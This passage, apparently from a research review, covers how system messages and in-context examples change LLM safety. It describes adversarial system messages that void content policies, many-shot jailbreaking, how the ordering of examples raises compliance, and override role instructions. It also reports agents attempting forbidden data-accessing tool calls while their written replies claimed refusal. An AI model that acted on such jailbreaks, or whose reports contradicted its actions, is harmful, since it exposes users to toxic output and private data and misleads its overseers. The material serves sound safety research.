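The supermarket's system message rules out any response that gives a verdict on wild mushrooms. A customer can narrow the allowed responses further by asking for an answer in French. Asking for a verdict doesn't change which responses are allowed, because no response can satisfy both that request and the system message.

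This procedure doesn't check whether an instruction is harmful. If the system message includes an instruction to be insulting, the procedure keeps only insulting responses, even if a customer asks for politeness.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to follow the ranking using simple tasks, each built around a high-ranked message with a rule that a program can check, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. A second model without safety guardrails writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, then tests the message and revises it based on the result. The program scores the first model's responses, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. In some tasks the password is not confidential and withholding it counts as a failure, so that a model can't succeed on them by merely learning to refuse.

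The training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model improved by deferring more to its system message, which was benign in these tests. During training, the hostile text was always in a lower-ranked message so that the program could grade responses against a fixed rule in the top-ranked one. The model therefore got no practice resisting a harmful system message, and the training might even make it more likely to obey one.

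One of the tests comes near that case, because deployers put their instructions in the developer message, and a deployer who orders something the provider forbids creates a conflict with the system message. GPT-5-Mini handled 86% of conflicts between the system and developer messages correctly both before and after the training, while its score on conflicts between the system message and the user rose from 84% to 95%. The test conflicts came from people trying to break earlier OpenAI models and cover all sorts of instructions, so the 86% doesn't measure how often the model resists harmful orders. The results do suggest that learning to resist users doesn't automatically teach a model to resist deployers.

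Later work has mostly refined the ranking. The paper on gravity-weighted training ranks instructions in five levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes current methods for tying an instruction's authority to the slot it arrives in, using a few labels that developers fix during training. Models also fail to follow the ranking fairly often in practice. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes a chain of command for instruction sources, but *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent tests in which proprietary models gave too much weight to the user's request.

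### Orders, permissions and personas in 2023

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of harmful system messages before any of this training existed. It tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its rates are out of date, but few later studies have compared as many kinds of instruction.

Wang and colleagues had the models continue unfinished texts from a public dataset. They chose 1,200 openings that the dataset marks as especially likely to draw toxic continuations and 1,200 that were not toxic. The benign system message called the model a helpful assistant. The adversarial one added that the provider's content policy did not apply and that rude language was preferable. The models wrote 25 continuations per opening, and Perspective API, an automated classifier, scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1. An opening counted as a failure if at least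 one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

| Model and system message | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (largest version), none | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, benign | 32% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, benign | 31% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, adversarial | 98% | 99% |
| GPT-4, adversarial | 100% | 100% |

Each opening had 25 tries, so these figures don't measure how often a single response is toxic. If every opening carried the same risk, a failure rate of 32% would need only a 1.5% chance of toxicity per continuation, and 98% would need about 14%. On toxic openings, the average highest score rose from 0.37 to 0.86 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.38 to 0.94 for GPT-4, so the worst continuations became much more toxic as well as more common.

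GPT-3, which had no training to follow instructions or to refuse, failed on 31% of the non-toxic openings. The newer models failed on 99% and 100% when given the adversarial message. If the message had only switched off their safety training, they might have failed at roughly GPT-3's rate. The comparison is loose because GPT-3 is a different model, but it suggests that the newer models were following the message's instructions, and that the loss of safety training explains only part of the rise.

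Wang and colleagues repeated the adversarial instructions in the user message to reinforce the system message, so it is unclear how much of the rise the system message caused. Separating the two effects would require a version with the instructions in only one place.

The system message also changed the effect of the user's text. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write new openings, which were more toxic on average than those from the dataset (0.96 against 0.76). Under the benign message, the new openings caused fewer failures than the dataset's, 13% for GPT-3.5 and 19% for GPT-4, perhaps because the models refused blatantly toxic text more readily. Under the adversarial message, the new openings no longer caused fewer failures, and their failure rates were 99% and 100%.

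A larger comparison covered 33 system messages in four groups: direct orders, role-play, messages that recast the task (for example, as a game with points for rudeness), and messages that asked for a reply written as a computer program. Each message was tested on the 1,200 toxic openings, with one continuation per opening. Direct orders produced the most toxic text on average, and role-play produced less. Wang and colleagues suspect that the long, complicated role-play messages were harder for the models to understand.

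The most toxic single message was nonetheless a role-play one, which gave the model a character and also directly ordered it to be toxic. The top three messages all told the model to add swear words. Because some messages combine role-play with direct orders, this comparison can't separate their effects. A better test would remove the character from the top message, keep the orders and see whether the score drops. The scoring also favours orders to swear, because toxicity classifiers easily detect swear words, even in a reply that wouldn't help anyone commit a crime.

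A separate test of bias compares permission with a direct order more cleanly. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,152 statements by applying 16 stereotypes, in three wordings each, to 24 groups, and measured how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed with them. The first system message was benign, the second permitted offensive statements in general, and the third also told the model to be hostile to the group in question. Compared with the benign message, permission raised agreement by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 5.7 for GPT-4. Adding the order to be hostile raised it by a further 34.6 and 53.5 points, respectively.

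Permission alone therefore accounts for about a tenth of the total rise in GPT-4 and less in GPT-3.5. The order never appeared without the permission, so its share of the rise includes any interaction between the two. An order alone might have raised harmful output less.

GPT-4 was more toxic and more biased than GPT-3.5 under adversarial system messages. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely. That is plausible, but it is hard to separate from a simpler explanation, that system messages of any kind had more effect on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues themselves mention concerns that system messages did not strongly influence GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also not more harmful in every test. When Yuan and colleagues used a role instruction without examples, GPT-3.5 produced more harmful replies than GPT-4.

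### Reasoning models under the same messages

Many developers now train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects safety training. They reused the 1,200 toxic openings on open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning versions. Developers had made the reasoning versions by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, by reinforcement learning that rewards good reasoning, or by distillation, where a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. The study used three benign system messages, six adversarial ones and five that forbade toxic text.

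In the paper's main comparison, the average toxicity score under benign messages was 17.7 out of 100 for the instruction-tuned models and 41.9 for those fine-tuned on reasoning. But the first average covers five models and the second only three, and the two models without a fine-tuned counterpart have low scores, which lowers the first average. The table below uses each model's published scores to compare every reasoning model with its own baseline. Each cell gives the average for the baselines, then for the reasoning models.

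| System message | Fine-tuning on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 24.0 → 41.9 | 9.7 → 31.4 | 20.0 → 20.3 |
| Adversarial | 47.5 → 49.2 | 22.7 → 44.9 | 37.7 → 45.1 |
| Forbids toxic text | 18.7 → 40.9 | 6.8 → 20.9 | 15.6 → 13.8 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning made the models more toxic under system messages that were benign or forbade toxicity, but hardly changed their toxicity under adversarial ones. The gap in toxicity between the adversarial and forbidding messages shrank from 29 points to 8. These models had become toxic regardless of the system message, so the problem was not excessive compliance with it. The gap grew from 16 points to 24 with reinforcement learning and from 22 to 31 with distillation, so those models did respond more to the system message.

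Each column averages only three or four models, and the results vary widely between them. The distilled 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models were less toxic than their baselines under all three kinds of message. But for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, toxicity rose from 8.1 to 50.1 under adversarial messages, which accounts for the whole increase in that cell. All these scores are averages over responses, whereas the 2023 scores took the worst of 25, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

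A model's resistance to one kind of harmful order is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Llama's baseline had a toxicity score of 8.1 under both benign and adversarial messages, so orders to be toxic had no visible effect on it. But on a version of the bias test, an automated judge found stereotyping in 0% of its responses under the benign message, 1% under the general permission and 79% under the order to be hostile to a named group. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen baseline had rates of 0%, 0% and 65%, while the 7-billion-parameter one stayed at 2% or below throughout. The 2023 result therefore holds up in some of these models, where permission had almost no effect and a targeted order had a large one.

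### Grok and the rules about tone

In July 2025 a style rule seems to have caused harm in a live product: Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which replies to posts on the social network X. On the morning of 8 July its operators noticed what they called undesired responses. The software developer Simon Willison calls the episode "Mecha-Hitler". According to an explanation that the @grok account posted four days later, the team ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on the instructions and found three lines responsible (quoted in Willison, 2025).

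One line instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending politically correct people. Another instructed it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply. The last instructed it to write replies that sounded human, kept people engaged and didn't repeat the post. None of these lines orders hateful text, though the first comes close to permitting it. According to the statement, they led Grok to set aside its core values to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce whatever a user had already brought into the thread, including hate speech.

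Like the laboratory tests, this is an ablation, and it is valuable because the instructions, users and harm were all real. But the passage Willison quotes lacks the details needed to judge it. It leaves out the rates of undesirable responses with and without the lines, the test posts, the number of responses, how the team decided that a response was undesirable, and whether the team removed the lines one at a time or together.

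The statement describes an interaction between the instructions and the thread. A rule to reflect the tone of a post may do a lot of damage in a hateful thread, even though it does little in a friendly one. The three lines may also have reinforced each other, in which case each could have looked like the main cause, as the role instruction and the examples did for GPT-4. The company could test this by including or removing each line in both kinds of thread, which makes 16 combinations. To run the same test, an outsider would need the model as it ran that morning, the rest of its instructions and the original threads. So far, the only evidence for the explanation comes from the company whose product failed.

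A controlled experiment with much milder instructions shows that a rule about how to answer can change how often models refuse. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models system messages with eight different priorities, none of which called for harm. One priority was to answer directly when that was safe, and another was to refuse requests that might enable harm.

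They analysed the refusals with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons why a model might refuse less. It may have become worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or it may have become less willing to refuse anything. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* the share of safe ones, and *z* the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

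*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d*′ measures how well the model separates the two kinds of request, and *c* measures how reluctant it is to refuse. The average *c* was 0.30 under the messages that stressed refusal and 0.55 under those that stressed answering, and *c* was higher under the latter in all 13 models. The priorities had much smaller and less consistent effects on *d*′. With *d*′ fixed at 2.4, roughly its average, this change in *c* would lower refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and refusals of safe ones from 7% to 4%.

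A deployer who asks for more direct answers probably gets fewer pointless refusals but also more unsafe compliance. The size of the effect is uncertain. The study compared two instructions, so it doesn't isolate what the answering rule adds to an empty system message. Some of the lost refusals were clarifying questions or offers of safe help. The study tested its newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

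### Orders to use tools

A deployer can also increase harmful output by asking the model to be thorough. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on six models that could call simulated tools, such as a database of patient records. Their scenarios covered six regulated fields, including finance, education and law, and involved requests for data that the model should not have fetched. Some of the requests were plain, and others used known manipulation techniques.

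Every system message gave the model a job and told it to use the available tools to help. The neutral version contained nothing else. The safety-reinforced version added three sentences about checking authorisation and protecting personal data. The tool-encouraging version added three sentences telling the model to call tools first, proactively and in full. A fixed program, with no automated judge, checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden call. The rates below come from about 756 runs per cell, all from February 2026.

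| Share of runs with a forbidden tool call | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |

Encouraging tool use raised the rate in five of the six models, by 5 to 15 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the increases for GPT-5.2, Grok and GLM remain significant, not those for Claude and Kimi. The neutral message already told the models to use their tools, so the effect might have been larger against a baseline without that instruction.

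DeepSeek instead made forbidden calls in a smaller share of runs, apparently because it called fewer tools of any kind. Its average dropped from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share with a forbidden call fell only from 86% to 78%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why an instruction to use tools reduced tool use.

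The same issue affects the comparison between models. Claude made no tool call in 74% of its neutral runs. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models made a forbidden call in 76% to 89% of runs, so Claude's low overall rate mostly reflects how rarely it uses tools. This comparison isn't quite fair to Claude, since a model that rarely calls tools may do so mainly in the scenarios that most encourage tool use. On legitimate tasks, the tool-encouraging message raised the rate of forbidden calls from 1.8% to 7.7%. This is consistent with the message increasing tool calls of all kinds, including some that happen to be forbidden.

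Under the tool-encouraging message, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply 266 times, but in 211 of those runs it had also attempted the forbidden call. A compliance rate based only on the text would count those 211 runs as refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training has mostly shaped what models write and carries over only partly to the choice of tools. Another possibility is that in some runs the model fetched the data before detecting the problem.

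### Is an obedient model unsafe?

In many of these experiments, the model did what its deployer told it to. Wang and colleagues consider this untrustworthy, but they also attribute GPT-4's higher toxicity to its skill at following instructions. Whether such a model has failed at safety or done its job depends partly on who should decide how it behaves.

There is a good case for counting compliance with system messages as success. Deployers need to control how their products talk, and some have decent reasons to want ugly text. A novelist's assistant has to write villains, and a team testing content filters needs abusive messages to feed them. The model usually can't verify the reason. If it overrides system messages whenever it has doubts, it will override sensible ones too, and the supermarket's mushroom rule is only useful if the model follows it even when a customer argues well against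 it. On this view, whoever writes a harmful instruction is responsible for the result, and the right safeguard is to control who may write system messages.

The argument for counting this as a failure is that the people at risk often didn't write the system message. Users usually can't see it and never agreed to it. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that someone who breaks into an application can rewrite it. Help with fraud also does the same damage to the victim whether the request arrives in the user's message or the system message, so a safeguard that any deployer can remove with a sentence gives that victim very little protection.

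In the formal version of the instruction hierarchy, whether a model should obey an order to produce harmful text depends on the starting set of responses, *B*₀. If *B*₀ contains every possible response, the order is valid and the model should obey. If *B*₀ excludes whatever the provider forbids, no response in *B*₀ satisfies the order, so the procedure skips it. Obeying would then be an instruction-following error as well as a safety failure. The dispute is therefore about what the provider should exclude, which surely depends on the harm. Many products can reasonably allow swearing, so a high toxicity score under an order to swear is weak evidence of a safety failure. But hardly any product needs the model to help with counterfeiting or to direct ethnic hostility at real users.

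Following instructions is a weaker defence when the instructions didn't ask for the harm. xAI asked for engaging replies that reflected the tone of the thread, and an employee given the same instructions would have understood that they didn't extend to joining in with hate speech. A model that joins in has followed the wording but not the intention, so it has both produced harmful output and failed to do what the deployer wanted. The forbidden tool calls are a less clear case. The messages did call for eager tool use, but according to the tool descriptions, the tools gave access to sensitive data.

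A test that uses only harmful system messages can't distinguish a model that declines harmful orders because it recognizes them from one that ignores its system message, since both would score very well. Researchers could pair each harmful order with a harmless one that is equally strict and unusual, and record how often the model obeys each. The *d*′ that Gupta and Tanwisuth calculate for requests would work for system messages too, and would be high for a model that follows the harmless orders and declines the harmful ones. The pairs would need to cover several kinds of harm, because the Llama baseline would have done well on orders to be toxic and badly on orders to be biased.

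## Unsafe examples in the prompt: what the model takes from them

An example in a prompt shows an assistant doing something, whereas a system message can tell the model to do it. Suppose a prompt contains twenty exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant helps, followed by a new harmful request. If the model helps too, there are several possible explanations. It may have learned that the assistant in this conversation does whatever users ask, or only that it answers harmful requests. It may have copied a format, such as opening every reply with the same words, which makes a refusal less likely. It may have inferred a persona who would give such answers and behave badly in other ways too. Or the content of the examples may be irrelevant, and the model may refuse less simply because the prompt is long.

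These possibilities lead to different predictions about benign examples. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, twenty answered questions about basil should increase harmful output as much as twenty about counterfeiting. If only compliance with harmful requests counts, the basil examples should have no effect. If the model infers a persona, they might make it safer, because a friendly kitchen helper is unlikely to explain fraud. If length is what matters, meaningless text should work as well as real examples of the same length.

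### Examples as evidence

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats each example as evidence about which behaviour applies. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this account to safety by describing a chat model as a mixture of a harmful behaviour, with weight λ, and a safe behaviour, with weight 1 − λ. Safety training makes λ small but probably never zero.

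An unsafe example contains an answer that the harmful behaviour would be likely to produce and the safe behaviour would not. If the answer is *r* times as likely under the harmful behaviour, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of that behaviour by *r*. After *k* such examples,

odds of the harmful behaviour = λ / (1 − λ) × *r*^*k*.

Take invented values of 1 in 10,000 for λ and 4 for *r*. The probability of the harmful behaviour is 0.6% after three examples, 9% after five, 62% after seven and 99% after ten. A researcher who stopped at three would report that examples have almost no effect. The formula also shows why lowering λ gives limited protection. Training that makes λ ten times smaller adds fewer than two to the number of examples it takes to reach the same odds. Wei and colleagues prove a version of this, in which the number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ.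 (Refusal examples push the odds the other way.)

The proof needs some strong assumptions. One is that any given request is equally likely under both behaviours, so that only the answers are evidence of which behaviour is in force. Another is that earlier exchanges affect which behaviour is in force but not how each behaviour answers a given request.

The Bayesian account's prediction for benign examples depends on which behaviours the model might be choosing between. If the harmful and safe behaviours would both give the same helpful answer about basil, *r* is 1 and the example changes nothing. If the safe behaviour sometimes refuses harmless questions, a helpful answer counts slightly in favour of the harmful one. If the harmful behaviour comes with a nasty persona, a pleasant answer counts against it. The account can therefore fit any effect of benign examples after the fact. It makes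 a firmer prediction that the order of the examples shouldn't matter, at least in this simple version, because multiplying the same numbers in any order gives the same product.

### From five examples to hundreds

Wei and colleagues tested up to 20 unsafe examples on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On a benchmark of about 500 harmful requests, the attack success rate was 0% with no examples, 1% with five, 46% with ten, 79% with fifteen and 81% with twenty. Yuan and colleagues found a similarly low rate, 1.0%, with three examples and no role instruction. Wei and colleagues took their examples from the same benchmark as the requests, which may have made the examples more effective. On another benchmark the rate rose less, from 11% with no examples to 65% with twenty.

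Anil, Durmus and colleagues raised the number of examples to hundreds in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), which became possible when developers extended how much text a model can read at once. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on requests about violence, deception and similar harms, while 256 worked consistently. The rate of harmful replies was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. In a separate test of yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to elicit harmful answers from all five models tested.

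The topics of the examples mattered too. Examples that all concerned discrimination did not get Claude 2.0 to help with deception, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself. This makes sense if the model infers both that the assistant complies and how far that behaviour extends. Answers about one kind of harm are weak evidence that the assistant will help with another, while answers about many kinds suggest that it will help with anything. The result is hard to explain if the model learns only that the assistant complies, or if only length matters.

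To study how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. They found that its average negative logarithm, which falls as the answer becomes more likely, follows a power law in the number of examples *n*:

−E[log *P*(harmful answer)] = *C* × *n*^(−α) + *K*.

*C* sets the starting level, α is the speed of learning and *K* is a floor. If α were 0.5 and *K* were zero, quadrupling the number of examples would halve the left-hand side, whether from 5 to 20 or from 50 to 200. Each additional example therefore has less effect than the one before. In the two-behaviour formula, every example multiplies the odds by the same amount, so that formula must be incomplete.

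Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised *C* but left α about the same, as did training on prompts full of unsafe examples paired with harmless replies. The models started out safer but learned from the examples as fast as before. With α at 0.5, four times as many examples would cancel the effect of doubling *C*. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using a different curve, derived from Bayes' theorem. It compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction and safety training, and found that the training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but not how readily the model learned it from examples.

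A falling curve of this kind doesn't guarantee harmful output. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. But *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that this model's rate of harmful replies stayed near zero across most of the range, even as the negative log-probability fell steadily. Part of the fall may have little to do with safety, since almost any text becomes easier to predict when more text precedes it. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported that unsafe examples worked on two small open chat models, Vicuna-7B and Starling-7B, but failed on Llama models, where the probability of a harmful answer rose at first and then levelled off.

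In newer models, the effect of a few examples seems to depend heavily on how the prompt presents them. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that GPT-5.4's rate of harmful replies rose from 0% with no unsafe examples to 94% with five. That result comes from one prompt design and five test requests. Unsafe examples written as plain questions and answers produced no harmful replies in 50 trials.

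### Benign and unsafe examples in one prompt

Most of these experiments added only unsafe examples, so examples of compliance in general, examples of compliance with harmful requests and prompt length all increased together. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) varied the mix of harmful and benign examples in prompts to models that accept images as well as text. Attack success rose with both the number and the share of harmful examples, and the paper treats benign examples as counter-evidence. But a larger share of harmful examples can mean more harmful ones, fewer benign ones or both, so the link between share and attack success doesn't establish that the benign examples had any effect.

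Dai and Patel separated the two by varying the number of benign examples, *N*_b, and the number of unsafe examples, *N*_h, independently. They compared three hypotheses about what determines the compliance rate:

- Under the total-count hypothesis, only *N*_b + *N*_h matters, because the model learns that the assistant complies.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only *N*_h matters. The model already answers harmless questions, so benign examples tell it nothing new.
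- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both numbers matter separately. Benign examples may raise compliance with harmful requests, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it, which they call dilution.

Dai and Patel tested instruction-tuned versions of four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, OLMo-3.1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The 1,404 harmful requests came from three benchmarks and did not overlap with the examples. They ran each request twice, with a new random draw of examples each time, so the results don't depend on a single set of examples, as those of the 2023 tests might. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with refusals disabled generated the answers in the examples. Dai and Patel cut each example to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length, and placed the benign examples before the unsafe ones except when testing the effect of order.

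The total-count hypothesis says that compliance depends only on the number of examples, so it should stay flat when the share of unsafe ones changes. An experiment tested this by fixing the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 examples and varying the unsafe share from none to all. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance generally rose with the unsafe share, and a chi-squared test, which checks whether rates differ by more than chance, rejected the hypothesis at every total. Length can't explain the rise, since the number of examples was constant within each comparison.

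The evidence against the total-count hypothesis is much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose compliance stayed low throughout. Dai and Patel also ran the test with benign examples made by rewriting the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. With these examples, they could not reject the hypothesis for GPT-OSS at any total, so their conclusion that all four models distinguish benign from unsafe examples is too confident for that model. The other three models showed the same pattern whether the benign examples were these rewrites, ordinary chat questions or harmless questions that sound risky. Those three seem to respond to whether a request is harmful, not to its topic or style.

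To separate the remaining hypotheses, Dai and Patel held the number of unsafe examples at 8, 16 or 32, added benign ones and fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(*N*_h + 1) + β₂ log(*N*_b + 1).

A positive β₂ means amplification, a negative one means dilution, and zero means benign examples have no effect. The last column of the table converts β₂ into the effect of going from no benign examples to 32, assuming natural logarithms.

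| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Effect of 32 benign examples on the odds of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | × 1.12 |

For Gemma, 32 benign examples would lower a compliance rate of 50% to about 33%. For GPT-OSS, they would raise a rate of 10% to about 11%, an increase that is statistically significant (*p* = 0.011) but too small to matter much in practice. Dai and Patel speculate that GPT-OSS's developers trained it to withstand long runs of unsafe examples but not mixtures of unsafe and benign ones.

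Adding benign examples greatly weakened the effect of the unsafe ones in Llama and Gemma. The order of the examples can't explain this, because the unsafe examples stayed right next to the final request and the extra benign ones came before them. In Llama, the benign examples could outweigh the unsafe ones. Its compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with 48 benign and 16 unsafe examples than with no examples. Benign examples had a similar effect in the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

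Dai and Patel think that benign examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. That fits the Bayesian account with *r* below 1, but they did not measure persona. A direct test could check whether unsafe examples also make the model ruder or less honest on unrelated questions, and whether benign examples reverse this. The regression is also limited because it has no term that multiplies the two counts, so it assumes that benign examples shift the log-odds equally whether the prompt contains 8 unsafe examples or 32.

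### The same model at three stages of training

Most developers release only the final version of a model, but OLMo's developers also publish earlier checkpoints. OLMo's post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample conversations. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

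After supervised fine-tuning, β₂ was +0.092, so 32 benign examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. It was −0.011 after DPO and −0.012 after reinforcement learning, neither distinguishable from zero. Judging by the published *p*-values, the drop at the DPO stage is about ten standard errors, so the drop itself is statistically significant.

The early checkpoint behaved partly as the total-count hypothesis predicts, with helpfulness about harmless things spilling over into harmful ones. DPO seems to have ended the spillover. Dai and Patel call preference optimisation the critical stage in their abstract, but in their discussion they say more carefully that it coincides with the change. The careful wording is better because a training stage combines a method with a set of data, and the DPO data may have contained comparisons that taught the model to tell harmful requests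 from harmless ones. Supervised training on similar material might have done the same. The comparison also covers only one model family, and Llama and Gemma ended up with dilution rather than the zero effect seen in OLMo.

Unsafe examples still raised the finished OLMo model's compliance with harmful requests, but examples of help with harmless requests no longer did.

### Unsafe examples count for more near the end

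Dai and Patel also arranged 32 benign and 32 unsafe examples in five ways. Llama, Gemma and OLMo complied most when all the unsafe examples came last, just before the request. They complied less when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and least when the unsafe examples came first or in the middle. Moving the unsafe examples from first to last raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. GPT-OSS's compliance rate barely changed with the order.

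With 16 unsafe examples and 48 benign ones, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the unsafe examples came last and with 22% to 32% in the other arrangements. With no examples, it complied with 22.4%. Researchers who tested only one of the other arrangements could have concluded that the 16 unsafe examples had almost no effect.

These results contradict the simple Bayesian formula, in which order is irrelevant. A modified version might still fit them if it assumes that the assistant's behaviour can change during a conversation. Recent exchanges would then be better evidence of how the assistant behaves now, and older ones should count for less. The assumption would be reasonable, because behaviour does change during real conversations. But the model may instead simply give more weight to nearby text, whatever that text is evidence of. We can't distinguish between these explanations using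 the order experiment.

The order effect also complicates the comparison of benign and unsafe examples. The regression coefficients come from prompts with the unsafe examples last, where they usually have the most effect. With the benign examples last, dilution might look even stronger, and OLMo's coefficient might not be zero.

### Copying the format without complying

Dai and Patel tested whether models only imitate the surface of the examples. If they do, a model that copies the examples' format should also copy their compliance. The researchers started every example answer with the same words, either a neutral label ("Answer:") or a short phrase agreeing to help, and checked separately whether the model copied the opening and whether it complied.

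Llama copied the format of the examples far more readily than their behaviour. With equal numbers of benign and unsafe examples, 86.9% of its refusals began with the neutral label. Changing the share of unsafe examples moved its compliance from 10.5 points below the no-example rate to 17 points above it, while its use of the label stayed between 86% and 92%. Gemma, by contrast, almost always dropped the examples' format when it refused. It used the agreeing phrase in 52.1% of the replies where it complied but in only 0.1% of its refusals. OLMo was more like Llama, though it copied less often, and GPT-OSS mostly gave a standard refusal.

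Llama's refusals also bear on the claim that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. About half of them (51.5%) opened with the phrase agreeing to help before refusing, so an agreeable opening clearly didn't commit the model to a harmful answer. Still, adding the phrase to the examples raised compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo. In Gemma it lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points. Dai and Patel suggest that Gemma may have treated the phrase as suspicious or that the phrase may have disrupted its usual wording, but they tested neither explanation.

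A model can therefore take format and compliance from an example at least partly independently. Unsafe examples raised Gemma's compliance more than Llama's, but measuring only how closely replies resembled the examples would have made Llama look more affected.

### When harmless or meaningless text weakens safety

Kim and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that the length of the context is the main factor and its content matters little. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with unsafe examples, benign examples, a mixture of the two, ordinary essays or meaningless placeholder text, and measured how often Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models gave harmful replies. In the Llama models, benign examples led to more harmful replies than unsafe ones at every length. Essays, meaningless text and a single example repeated over and over often led to at least as many harmful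 replies as unsafe examples did.

Their own results make "length" a rather imprecise explanation. As prompts got longer, the rate of harmful replies typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. With essays, the early peak came at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens instead. If only the number of tokens mattered, the peak should have stayed in the same place.

Both teams tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Benign examples made it safer in one study and less safe in the other, but the studies' designs differ in several ways.

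| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,404, some of which the models answer without any examples | 50, chosen because models refused them without examples |
| Role instruction in the benign-example tests | None that encourages harm | One that tells the model its restrictions are off |
| Longest prompts | 128 examples, at most about 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
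| Layout of examples | Earlier turns of the conversation | Text with "User" and "Assistant" labels |
| Outcome | Share of requests not refused | Share of replies that GPT-4o judges harmful |

Length probably doesn't explain the difference between the results. The length ranges overlap, and Kim and colleagues found benign examples more damaging to Llama even in short prompts. The outcome measures are also more similar than they look, because GPT-4o was instructed to decide mainly by whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. Both measures could count a garbled reply as a safety failure, and garbled replies may be more common after 100,000 tokens of meaningless text.

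The choice of requests may explain part of the gap. Without any examples in the prompt, Llama complied with a third of Dai and Patel's requests, so benign examples had plenty of room to lower the compliance rate. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models had refused under an ordinary instruction, so benign examples couldn't have shown a protective effect unless something else had first raised the rate.

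The role instruction probably raised harmful output, and it seems the likeliest reason that Kim and colleagues disagree with Dai and Patel. Kim and colleagues tested unsafe examples with three instructions. Under an ordinary one asking for a helpful chatbot, the models mostly resisted, though harmful output rose somewhat near the maximum length. An early peak, a fall and a second rise appeared mainly under the other two, which were written to override safety training. Kim and colleagues then used one of those two in all the later comparisons of benign, unsafe and meaningless text. Those comparisons therefore measure how surrounding text affects a model already told to drop its restrictions, whereas Dai and Patel measured how examples affect a model without such an instruction. Both results can be true if the role instruction and the surrounding text interact, as the role instruction and the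 examples did in GPT-4 in 2023.

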